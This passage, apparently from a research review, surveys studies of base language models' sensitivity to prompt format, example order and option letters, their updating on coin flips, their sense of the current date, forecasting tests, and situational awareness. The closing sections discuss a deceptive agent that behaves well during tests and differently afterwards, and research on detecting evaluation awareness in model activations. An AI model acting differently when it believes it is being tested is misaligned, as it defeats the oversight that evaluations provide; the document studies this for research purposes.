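In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced such swings in GPT-3 to three biases. The model favoured labels that were common in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common on the web. As an example of the third bias, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a balanced set of 14 topics. A good predictor should show some of the first bias, since three positive reviews out of four suggest that the next will be positive too. The second is harder to justify. After three positive examples and then one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. One negative review is weak evidence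 that the list is sorted and has just reached its negative part, though a model might reasonably guess this because nothing in the prompt indicates that the list was shuffled.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied formatting more systematically in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats from field names such as "Passage", separators such as a colon, spacing, and list numbering styles, excluding combinations that people would be unlikely to write. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and field names. For each of 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues sampled ten equivalent formats, kept the worked examples and their order fixed, and measured the gap in performance between the best and worst formats.

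The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2 13B. Scoring usually compared only the probabilities of the valid answers, so these gaps don't come from models replying in an unexpected form. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the format can change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the result reversed by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time.

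Option letters have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter and measured accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives their results for three base models, in per cent.

| Model | Original order | All answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
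|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |

The bias shrank in most cases when Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters and compared the probabilities of the options' full text, so it comes more from the letter tokens than from the position of the option. Models of different sizes in the same family favoured different letters despite having the same training data. This counts against the explanation Zheng and colleagues had expected, which was that some letters may be correct more often in the published questions in the training text. Five worked examples reduced the bias but could also change which letters a model favoured. LLaMA 30B, for example, chose C too rarely without examples and too often with them.

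### Correcting for an empty input

Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-3's bias by replacing the review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, the model gave this empty input a 61.8% chance of being positive, when an even split would be appropriate. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the empty input gets 0.7 for "positive" and a real review gets 0.8. Dividing gives 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 for "positive" and 0.2/0.3 = 0.667 for "negative", so the corrected probability of "positive" is

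1.143 / (1.143 + 0.667) = 0.63.

The review is still more likely positive than negative, but the evidence is much weaker than it looked. A review with a raw probability of 0.65 would fall to 0.44 and change its label. Accuracy can swing so widely because a moderate shift in all the probabilities moves many reviews across the 50% line, even if the model still ranks them well. For one of the prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would give 94% accuracy.

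The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it less dependent on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call it calibration in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, rather than matching probabilities to frequencies. The correction replaces the model's starting probabilities with even ones. If 70% of the reviews in this kind of document are positive, the raw 0.8 may have been right and the corrected 0.63 too low. "N/A" also carries some evidence, because it suggests a form with missing entries. Zhao and colleagues average over three different empty inputs to reduce the dependence on any one of them. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem for option letters by estimating the bias from real questions with their options rearranged.

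### Newer models and the effect of size

Recent studies mostly find that larger models are less sensitive to formatting, but none finds that the sensitivity has disappeared. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. They masked different combinations of words in each question to work out how much each combination contributed to the model's score for the right answer, then measured how much these contributions changed between templates. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 2, the models ranged from 1.27 for the post-trained Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base model Mistral 7B.

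Within a model series, larger models were less sensitive, and almost all base models were more sensitive than their post-trained versions. Worked examples reduced sensitivity in every model, and in most models the first example made the largest difference. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same, so a high score means the computation is unstable, not necessarily that the prediction is wrong. The masked questions are also unlike ordinary text.

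Reviews of the literature disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites recent work in which larger and instruction-tuned models tend to be less sensitive. In its own experiments, fine-tuning on a single fixed instruction reliably reduced sensitivity to rewording in Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion the result depended on the instruction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes that instability does not vanish with scale, citing a rise in the standard deviation across prompts from 0.133 in the 7B Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 in the 70B version. The Llama 2 chat models are older and post-trained, so the comparison by Qin and colleagues is better evidence about current base models.

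The order of examples still matters too, and *Order Matters* (2025) reports that orders which work well everywhere are hard to find. But the effect can be small on familiar questions. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) put eight worked examples before each of 1,200 MMLU questions and tried 16 random orders with a post-trained Qwen2.5 7B. The probability of the right answer varied across orders with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points on average. When they averaged the model's predictions over all orders, it got 359 questions wrong, and 319 of those were wrong in every order.

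*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five orders of the same examples. As more examples were added, the variation between orders stayed low on classification tasks but grew on reasoning tasks, where the examples include worked solutions. Part of this growth could be legitimate, because one solution may prepare the reader for the next, but it is still a concern for the plan to sample research.

### Updating on coin flips

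All these tests check whether predictions stay the same when they should. Coin flips can test whether predictions change by the right amount, because the ideal answer is known. An observer who starts out thinking every bias of the coin is equally likely, and has seen k heads in n flips, should give heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models with 50 versions of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads a probability above 50%. Gupta and colleagues call this a badly calibrated starting point. That is true for a fair coin, but the probability may be accurate for text if people who write about a single flip report heads more often. By contrast, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near 50% in the experiment by Marks and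 colleagues.

Gupta and colleagues then added the results of earlier flips to the prompt. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips helped further, but even 100 did not give an exact match. Size made little difference among Pythia base models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest was often somewhat worse than the smaller ones.

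They studied the updating itself with a coin that came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. They fitted a version of the ideal rule that multiplies the weight of each past flip by γ at every step. All flips count equally if γ = 1, but if γ is below 1, their total weight can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), the value shown in the last column.

| Base model | Fitted γ | Largest total weight, in flips |
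|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

The models seem to discount older flips more heavily than Gupta and colleagues suggest when they describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. On these figures, Llama 3.1 8B gives a flip from ten steps back 28% of the weight of the latest one, and OLMoE uses little more than the last flip or two. Some discounting is sensible when a coin's bias can change, as it did here, so the figures may not apply to a stable coin. The models clearly move in the right direction as evidence accumulates, but how much they use older flips is less certain.

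Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured memory more directly in nine chat models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the same coin flips either as a list or as a count of heads and tails, then added 16 new flips and compared the influence of the old and new evidence. For an ideal observer, 64 old flips should have as much influence as 64 new ones in either format. For the models, 64 old flips were worth 20 to 53 new ones as a list and 9 to 151 as a count. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first reasoned and wrote down the counts, the old flips were worth 58 to 67 new ones in both formats.

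These models are post-trained, so the exact figures may not carry over to base models. But a predictor that gives about the right probability now may still adjust it far too much or too little after the next piece of evidence, and a calibration test on single answers would not detect this.

### The martingale test

Another test needs no knowledge of the coin's true bias. Suppose an ideal observer has seen two flips, both heads, and so gives heads a probability of 3/4. The observer now imagines one more flip, with those odds. After an imagined heads the prediction rises to 4/5, and after an imagined tails it falls to 3/5. The average is

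3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4,

the same as before. Imagined data contain no new information, so on average they should not move the prediction. A sequence of predictions with this property is called a martingale. If a model's predictions moved to 0.9 and 0.5 instead, the average would be 0.8, and its own samples would have shifted its forecast without any new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. They showed each model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and checked whether its average prediction drifted further than an ideal observer's would. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent at 100 flips, perhaps because each flip adds a small chance of going wrong, as happens in long generated passages.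 Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the flips were replaced with numbers drawn from a bell curve. They also checked how quickly uncertainty shrank as the models saw more flips. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closest to the ideal rate, while uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. This is right if the model should treat the data as exchangeable. The tester knows that the data are exchangeable, but the model may not have that information. Lists of numbers on the web often follow a trend or repeat, and people who invent coin flips tend to alternate too much. An ideal predictor of text would still assign some probability to these patterns after 50 flips, and could fail the martingale test as a result. The results rule out the simplest account, in which a base model is a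 Bayesian observer of independent data, but the model could still be conditioning on the prompt in the sense used in the predictive-model story.

Chlon and colleagues reply that training doesn't penalise order effects as such, only their cost in log loss, and they derive that cost. Let b be the ideal prediction, q the model's prediction for one order, and q̄ its average over all orders. Then

average of D(b‖q) = D(b‖q̄) + J,

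where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and J, which is never negative, is the price of using one arbitrary order. If the ideal probability is 0.7 and two equally likely orders give 0.6 and 0.8, the average loss from using a single order is 0.025 nats, and averaging the two predictions removes it completely. After 256 random binary symbols, the total excess loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version, once Chlon and colleagues had mixed in 1% of an even distribution to prevent extreme probabilities.

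Order effects can be sizeable even when they add little to the loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared gap between the predictions for two random orders is at most twice the average excess loss in nats, so an excess of 0.01 nats allows a typical gap of up to 14 percentage points. Log loss puts little pressure on a model to remove gaps of that size, as with small calibration errors.

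They also looked inside the Qwen2.5 7B base model. A simple probe could read the number of symbols and their total from its activations almost perfectly, and copying the relevant activations from one prompt to another largely transferred the prediction too. The model therefore does use counts of what it has seen. To find the source of the order effects, they changed only each token's position number. Restarting the numbering within each example cut the variance across orders by a factor of about 21, while log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The network needs position information for ordinary text, and some of it also affects predictions where position is irrelevant.

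### When the prompt contradicts what the model remembers

The plan to predict research from worlds without advanced AI depends on counterfactual prompts, which contain something that conflicts with the training text. The model then has to weigh the prompt against what it learned in training. Suppose a document says that the French parliament is in Lyon. If 85 of every 100 documents like this are novels or imagined scenarios that keep the parliament in Lyon, and the other 15 contain a mistake and soon return to Paris, a good predictor should give Lyon a probability of 85% when the location next comes up. More details that fit the invented world should raise this figure, and signs of careless writing should lower it. If a model reverted to Paris no matter how firmly the document had established Lyon, it would not be conditioning on the prompt.

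The coin study contains a simple version of this conflict. Gupta and colleagues began some prompts with the claim that the writer's coins land on heads a certain percentage of the time. Base models generally still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. Post-trained models followed the stated figure more closely, mainly when it was 0% or 100%. A predictor might doubt a claim that coins land on heads 20% of the time, but someone who has just written that their coins never land on heads is unlikely to report heads next.

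Text in the prompt can also influence a model's answer more than it should. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 2.7B four completed facts and asked it to complete a fifth. In 50.2% of cases it repeated one of the four earlier answers, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. The examples kept the model from giving facts it might otherwise have recalled.

The effect of the evidence seems to depend on its form. Li and colleagues measured how closely a model's prediction for the next flip followed the prompt, on a scale where 1 means exactly. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 0.74 for a list of 64 flips and 0.01 for a stated rate. When they instead asked for an estimate of how many of the next 100 flips would be heads, the smaller models followed stated rates much more closely than lists. A text predictor could easily learn to rely more on lists when predicting the next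 flip, since repetition is a good guide to the next item in a list, while few documents state a probability and then report outcomes that match it.

In the coin study, small base models made almost no use of a plainly stated probability. Counterfactual prompts may have the same problem if they describe a world without advanced AI just by stating that there is none, or by giving a date. Several documents that look as if they come from such a world may work better. However, this evidence comes from coins and small models, and a large base model may handle a stated premise in a story far better than a stated probability.

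### How much is inference about the source

A defender of the predictive-model story can explain much of this sensitivity. Without worked examples, a base model has to infer what kind of document it is in from a few clues, such as capitals or separators. That fits Qin and colleagues' finding that base models are more sensitive than post-trained ones and that one example makes a large difference. Inference about the source could also explain the heads bias and some of the failures on the martingale test.

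This explanation can't easily account for why models from the same family favour different option letters. If exam papers contained a real pattern, models with the same training data should have learned the same one. A smaller model might learn it less well, but it would then have a weaker preference for the same letter, not a preference for a different one. The experiments by Lu and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since the best order of examples for one GPT-3 model was almost no help in predicting the best order for another. The position experiment also traces part of the order effect to how the network represents position, even for symbols whose order carried no information.

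Averaging predictions over several orders or letter assignments is a reasonable way to reduce this noise. Averaging over formats is riskier, because if a forum layout and an exam layout imply different sources, the average is a prediction for a mixture of the two, and the user may have wanted only the exam.

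## Testing what the model predicts about dates and the future

A date is strong evidence about where a document came from. A date later than the end of the training data also tests whether the data-collection process the model predicts (its "camera") is fixed in time. Suppose a base model's training text ends in December 2023, and the prompt is the opening of a newspaper article dated March 2035. The model might predict what newspapers will print in 2035, or what people wrote before 2024 in articles they gave that date.

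Log loss rewards a model for imitating the writers of its training text, who all wrote before 2035. No training document dated 2035 is a real report from that year, so a model that matches its training text should treat the date as a sign of fiction, speculation or a misprint. Its continuations of a document with that date would then be poor forecasts of 2035, even if the model were perfectly calibrated about text.

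Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might predict real documents from years after its training data ends, because pretraining text carries many different dates and developers often train models further on newer text. They don't take a position on whether this would be better than a model confined to the present. A model that really predicts 2035 might reproduce the writing of dangerous AI systems. A model confined to the present can only offer work that someone could plausibly produce now, and if the prompt contains a result far beyond current research, it may infer that something strange produced it.

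### The trials with future-dated articles

Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often classified an article as inauthentic when the date given was after 2022 but authentic when the date was earlier, even if nothing else in the text indicated its date. The effect was inconsistent, and the same article could be classified as inauthentic with a date of 2050 but authentic with 2100. The model also failed to detect obvious inconsistencies, accepting an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and one about snow in New York dated July. In other trials, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own present even when the instructions set the text in the future.

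Hubinger and colleagues concluded only tentatively that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They also removed from their paper an example in which a future date seemed to change the model's output, because they were unsure after further trials whether the effect was real.

OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002, so it was not a base model. Its answers about whether an article is authentic may also differ from what it would predict. A model that fails to flag snow in July may make little use of datelines, in which case its answer about 2050 reveals little about its camera. A more informative test would give a base model the same articles with dates before and after the end of its training data, and compare the continuations. No such test seems to have been published.

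### Which year a base model treats as the present

More recent work measures a model's sense of the present through grammar. After "In 1960 there", the next word is probably "was", and after "In 2060 there" it is probably "will". The year in which present and future verbs overtake past ones marks the model's implied present. In 13 base models, this year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data, according to van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

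They also found that a single direction in OLMo 2 7B's activations, above the last token of the year, carries the information that determines the tense. When they replaced the activation along this direction with the one from a prompt about a different year, the predicted tense changed to match. The network therefore represents years as past or not yet past. The evidence for events is weaker, because two other tests that relied on facts instead of verb tense did not recover the current year cleanly.

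This doesn't require the model to have learned when its data ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed the phrase "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo 2's training text. Based on the counts alone, the present would be 2020 in the first stage of pretraining and 2024 in the second. The 7B model's estimate moved from 2022 to 2024 between the same stages, so the model may do little more than reproduce verb frequencies.

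Asking for the year directly gives a very different answer. Given ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is", OLMo 2 base checkpoints produced years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, each with a probability of only about 4–6%. After supervised fine-tuning, whenever a prompt produced a year, it was 2023, with a probability of 50–60%. Fine-tuning on data that contained no years still made the 1B model converge on one year, 2021.

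The base model's answers are roughly what a good predictor of text should give, even though they look like a failure. Its training documents come from many years, and a sentence about the current year could be from any of them. A base model only has to estimate when the current document was written, so it doesn't need a fixed present date, whereas the assistant is a single character and does need one.

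Changing that estimate through the prompt may be hard. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with a system prompt that stated the year, then changed the stated year to each of 351 targets. The model's answers about the current year matched the target 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5 27B, got the tense right for 53.3% of targets. A stated date can therefore change what a model writes about the date while barely changing its other predictions. These models are post-trained, though, and a base model might respond better to a whole document full of period detail.

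### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually give a cutoff date for a model's training data, but what the model knows best is often several years older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They treated the month whose versions a base model predicted best as its effective cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues later repeated the measurement on newer models and set it beside the verb-tense estimate:

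| Base model | Training data ends | Best-predicted Wikipedia version | Present implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

RedPajama's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the 2019 versions of articles. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to web crawls. A new crawl still contains many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so older versions of an article can outnumber the newest one.

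Questions whose answers change over time show a similar lag. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied the Llama 2 70B base model, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022. On questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, the model's answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. Fine-tuning it on answers from 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%, without any date in the prompt. The training questions were ones the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so much of the gain probably came from newer facts that it had learned but did not give by default.

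The physical camera in the predictive-model story is therefore less clearly defined than a phrase like "these websites from 2015 to 2022" suggests. The training data does have a last date, but the text before it is spread unevenly over time, and a model given an undated prompt makes predictions weighted towards older documents.

Asking an assistant for its cutoff is even less reliable. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked post-trained models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but OpenAI gave July 2024, and the drop came in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, which may reflect separate stages of training. Refusals complicate these measurements, because an assistant may decline to answer questions about events that its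 network has learned about.

### Training with date labels

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to get real predictions of the future. Developers could train a model on documents in date order, so that it always has to predict text written later than anything it has seen. Or they could label each document with its date and source, then prompt the model with a trusted source and a future date.

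*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) had earlier tested date labels on a small scale. It trained T5, a model that fills in missing words, on news from 2010 to 2018 with the year in front of each text. On news from 2019 and 2020, the labelled model had a perplexity of 13.6 on the missing tokens (lower is better), compared with 14.4 for a model trained on the same text without labels. Both models did better on news from the training years, with perplexities of 11.3 and 11.7.

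Neither model predicted any of the tested facts that changed after 2018. The labelled model only carried the old facts forward more reliably. But its uncertainty changed sensibly, with confidence falling faster for facts that had changed before. On 86 invented prompts about later years, its average uncertainty was highest for facts that change often, such as where an annual event takes place, and lowest for facts that should never change, such as the location of a landmark. The labels had appeared only on news, so the model hadn't learned to associate unfamiliar years with fiction. That may be why it could extend its knowledge a few years ahead. The result supports the labelling proposal, although the test measured whether uncertainty rose in the right order, not whether the probabilities were accurate.

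*Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) trains models on dated documents to generate text that resembles later writing. Such a model might forecast better, but its success would not show that ordinary pretraining produces the same ability.

### Models that have seen only the past

Another approach is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, then test it on what happened next. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a checkpoint for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

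Two recent projects measured how well models trained only on text from before a cutoff date predict descriptions of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, and similar models on short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, each with its year. The log loss per byte of text began to rise around each model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while the loss for a modern Llama model was nearly flat. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar rise on nearly 5,000 events for talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. The rise was steepest for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and the loss then plateaued.

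These curves confirm that the cutoffs mostly worked, but they provide little evidence about forecasting. A model that assigned a high probability to a Moon landing would still assign a low probability to the name Neil Armstrong. A fairer test would compare the probabilities of outcomes described in almost the same words, such as a win for one side or the other in an election. Both projects leave forecasting tests for later. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Many people in 1930 might have written the same, so we can't tell from this anecdote whether talkie was forecasting or imitating someone's forecast.

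Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. An earlier version of talkie could name Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13B version can give some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running serial that their filter had dated by its first year of publication. Leaks were rare overall. Even under their looser standard, no model they tested recalled more than 0.9% of later events. But the base TypewriterLM met the stricter standard on only 0.9% of events before its cutoff, so low recall of later events may partly reflect a weak model.

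Models with more recent cutoffs can be trained on more text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that its models, which have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens, score within a few percentage points of leading open models on standard tests. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Both papers evaluate forecasts mainly by investment returns. Returns can show that a model extracts useful information, but not whether its probabilities match outcomes.

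### Forecasts from base models

The most direct test would give a base model questions that were settled after its training data ended and compare its probabilities with what happened. *FOReCAst* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) came closest, using yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It put one worked example in the prompt and calculated confidence from token probabilities. The number of questions falls from 401 for GPT-2 to 145 for OLMo 2, which is consistent with testing each model only on questions that closed after its cutoff.

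| Base model | Training data ends | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | December 2017 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | March 2020 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM 7B | December 2021 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA 7B | August 2022 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 7B | March 2023 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

These results are poor, since a constant forecast of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 or better. None of the newer models was more accurate than GPT-2 XL, and only BLOOM 7B had a clearly better Brier score. Questions closer to a model's cutoff were not clearly easier.

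However, the scores don't measure calibration well. Yuan and colleagues define their Brier score by comparing the model's confidence with a figure based on the Metaculus crowd's final forecast, not with the outcome. That figure can't exceed 0.73, even if the crowd was certain and right. Under this definition, OLMo 7B could score 0.82 only if the crowd had typically given the true outcome a chance of about 10% or less just before the question closed. That is hard to believe, so the published scores may come from a different calculation.

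The method for extracting an answer also had a large effect on the results. For LLaMA 7B, changing the rule for combining ten outputs cut the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.29, while accuracy barely changed. OLMo 7B's accuracy was 21%, far worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the format. Its instruction-tuned version reached 65%. There seems to be no good published measurement of calibration for a large, recent base model on events after its training data ended.

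### Leaks and post-training in forecasting tests

Most forecasting results come from assistants, and post-training has altered the probabilities these models give. GPT-4 was overconfident on prediction-market questions in *are language models good at making predictions*, but this is weak evidence about its base model. Good results from models trained to forecast are also weak evidence about base models, because the skill may come from that training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that training on forecasting questions improved both accuracy and calibration.

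Leaked knowledge of outcomes can make any model look like a better forecaster than it is. The GPT-4 test could not rule this out, as its author acknowledged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, even when its output denies any knowledge of later events. The release date is a safer boundary if the model's weights don't change afterwards. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) instead discards markets that resolved within a six-month window around the cutoff.

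Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models had an average Brier score of 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs, which they were told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and 0.24 on later questions. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same questions, so the later ones were only slightly harder. The models' scores also jumped at each model's own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

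*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that models used more knowledge from after May 1, 2009 when prompted with "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when explicitly instructed to use only information from before that date. This suggests a risk for the plan to predict research from a world without advanced AI. The plan relies on the setting to keep later knowledge out, and a base model has not been trained to follow explicit instructions.

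A commenter on the GPT-4 test, Sune, proposed a method better suited to base models. The tester writes the start of a story that describes the situation, samples many continuations, and counts how many end with the event happening. Sune noted that this works only if the stories in the training text aren't biased towards certain endings. Researchers could check for such a bias using models with yearly data cutoffs, for example by running the test on a model whose data ended in 2013 and comparing its story endings with a decade of known outcomes.

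## Testing situational awareness in base models

A base model can infer a good deal about a document from its opening, including roughly when someone wrote it. Proponents of the predictive-model story accept this, but they assume that pretraining is slow to produce situational awareness, which a deceptive agent would need. That assumption is hard to test because a model that only predicts text well can pass many tests of situational awareness.

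### Facts about models, recognition of tests, and self-location

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and use models like it, and can recognise which of these stages it is in. Its knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. They compare a model without self-locating knowledge to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medicine for a serious illness. He won't look for the medicine, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a third-party and a first-party understanding of the world.

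People write about language models, just as they write about chemistry, so pretraining rewards knowledge of both. It also rewards recognising test questions, because the same question gets different answers in an exam paper and on a forum. A good base model should therefore distinguish benchmark questions from chats with users, and continue them differently.

Neither ability requires the conclusion "I am the model now being tested". A predictor can recognise an exam question as text that somebody wrote and posted, without representing that its own output is about to be marked. A deceptive agent needs that conclusion to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, so self-location is the ability that counts directly against the training story. A base model's different behaviour on test prompts counts against the story only to the extent that the type of document can't explain it.

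### The first tests, from 2023 and 2024

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. The base version of GPT-4 scored above the 27.4% that a model would get by guessing, and chat models generally scored higher than their base models.

A total score can't separate self-location from the other two abilities. One part of the dataset, reused in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), has 400 questions about whether the model is currently under its developers' oversight. Half contain prompts typical of tests, and the other half prompts typical of real use. The questions are about the model itself, but a text classifier with no representation of itself as a model could still answer them. GPT-4's base model may have beaten chance through self-location, or just by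 knowing what tests look like.

Berglund and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether a model acts on facts that appeared only in its training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers in German. The training text included no example answers from any of the seven. The test prompt then asked for a chatbot's reply to an English question. For Pangolin, the model had to reply in German, although nothing in the prompt mentioned German.

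The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% when the training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute this difference to noise in the scoring. The score rose to 17% when they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead. When they also added example answers from three other chatbots, accuracy increased with model size in both families. The best model scored 9% on a harder version that replaced the chatbot's name with a phrase such as "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine the fact that a company called Latent makes Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin answers in German.

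In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave contradictory descriptions of each chatbot. Other training text confirmed one of the two descriptions for 40 of the 60 chatbots. When one outlet was right in 75% of these cases, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. The model had learned which outlet was more reliable, much as a predictor of text should.

A model could succeed at this without self-location, because each prompt indicated which AI was speaking and the model could simply predict what Pangolin would write. Berglund and colleagues present the skill as a building block of situational awareness. They thought that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness and did not know that they were language models.

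They also found that facts of this kind can start to affect a model's behaviour later in training. They trained LLaMA 7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model previously trained on text about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time, while a model whose training text left out Pangolin never learned to get the larger reward. Knowledge about tests that has little effect on a base model could likewise affect its behaviour once reinforcement learning begins.

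### Probing the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed signs of test awareness through the training of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes tests from real use. To find it, they reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, by Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025). Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contains a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other a phrase such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they took the activations at the last token and averaged the differences:

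v = (1/16) × Σ [a(real-use prompt) − a(test prompt)].

They then scaled v to length 1. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto this direction, and a low score means the prompt looks like a test. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but if they had only two and the average difference were (3, 4), the direction would be (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (2, 1) would then score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

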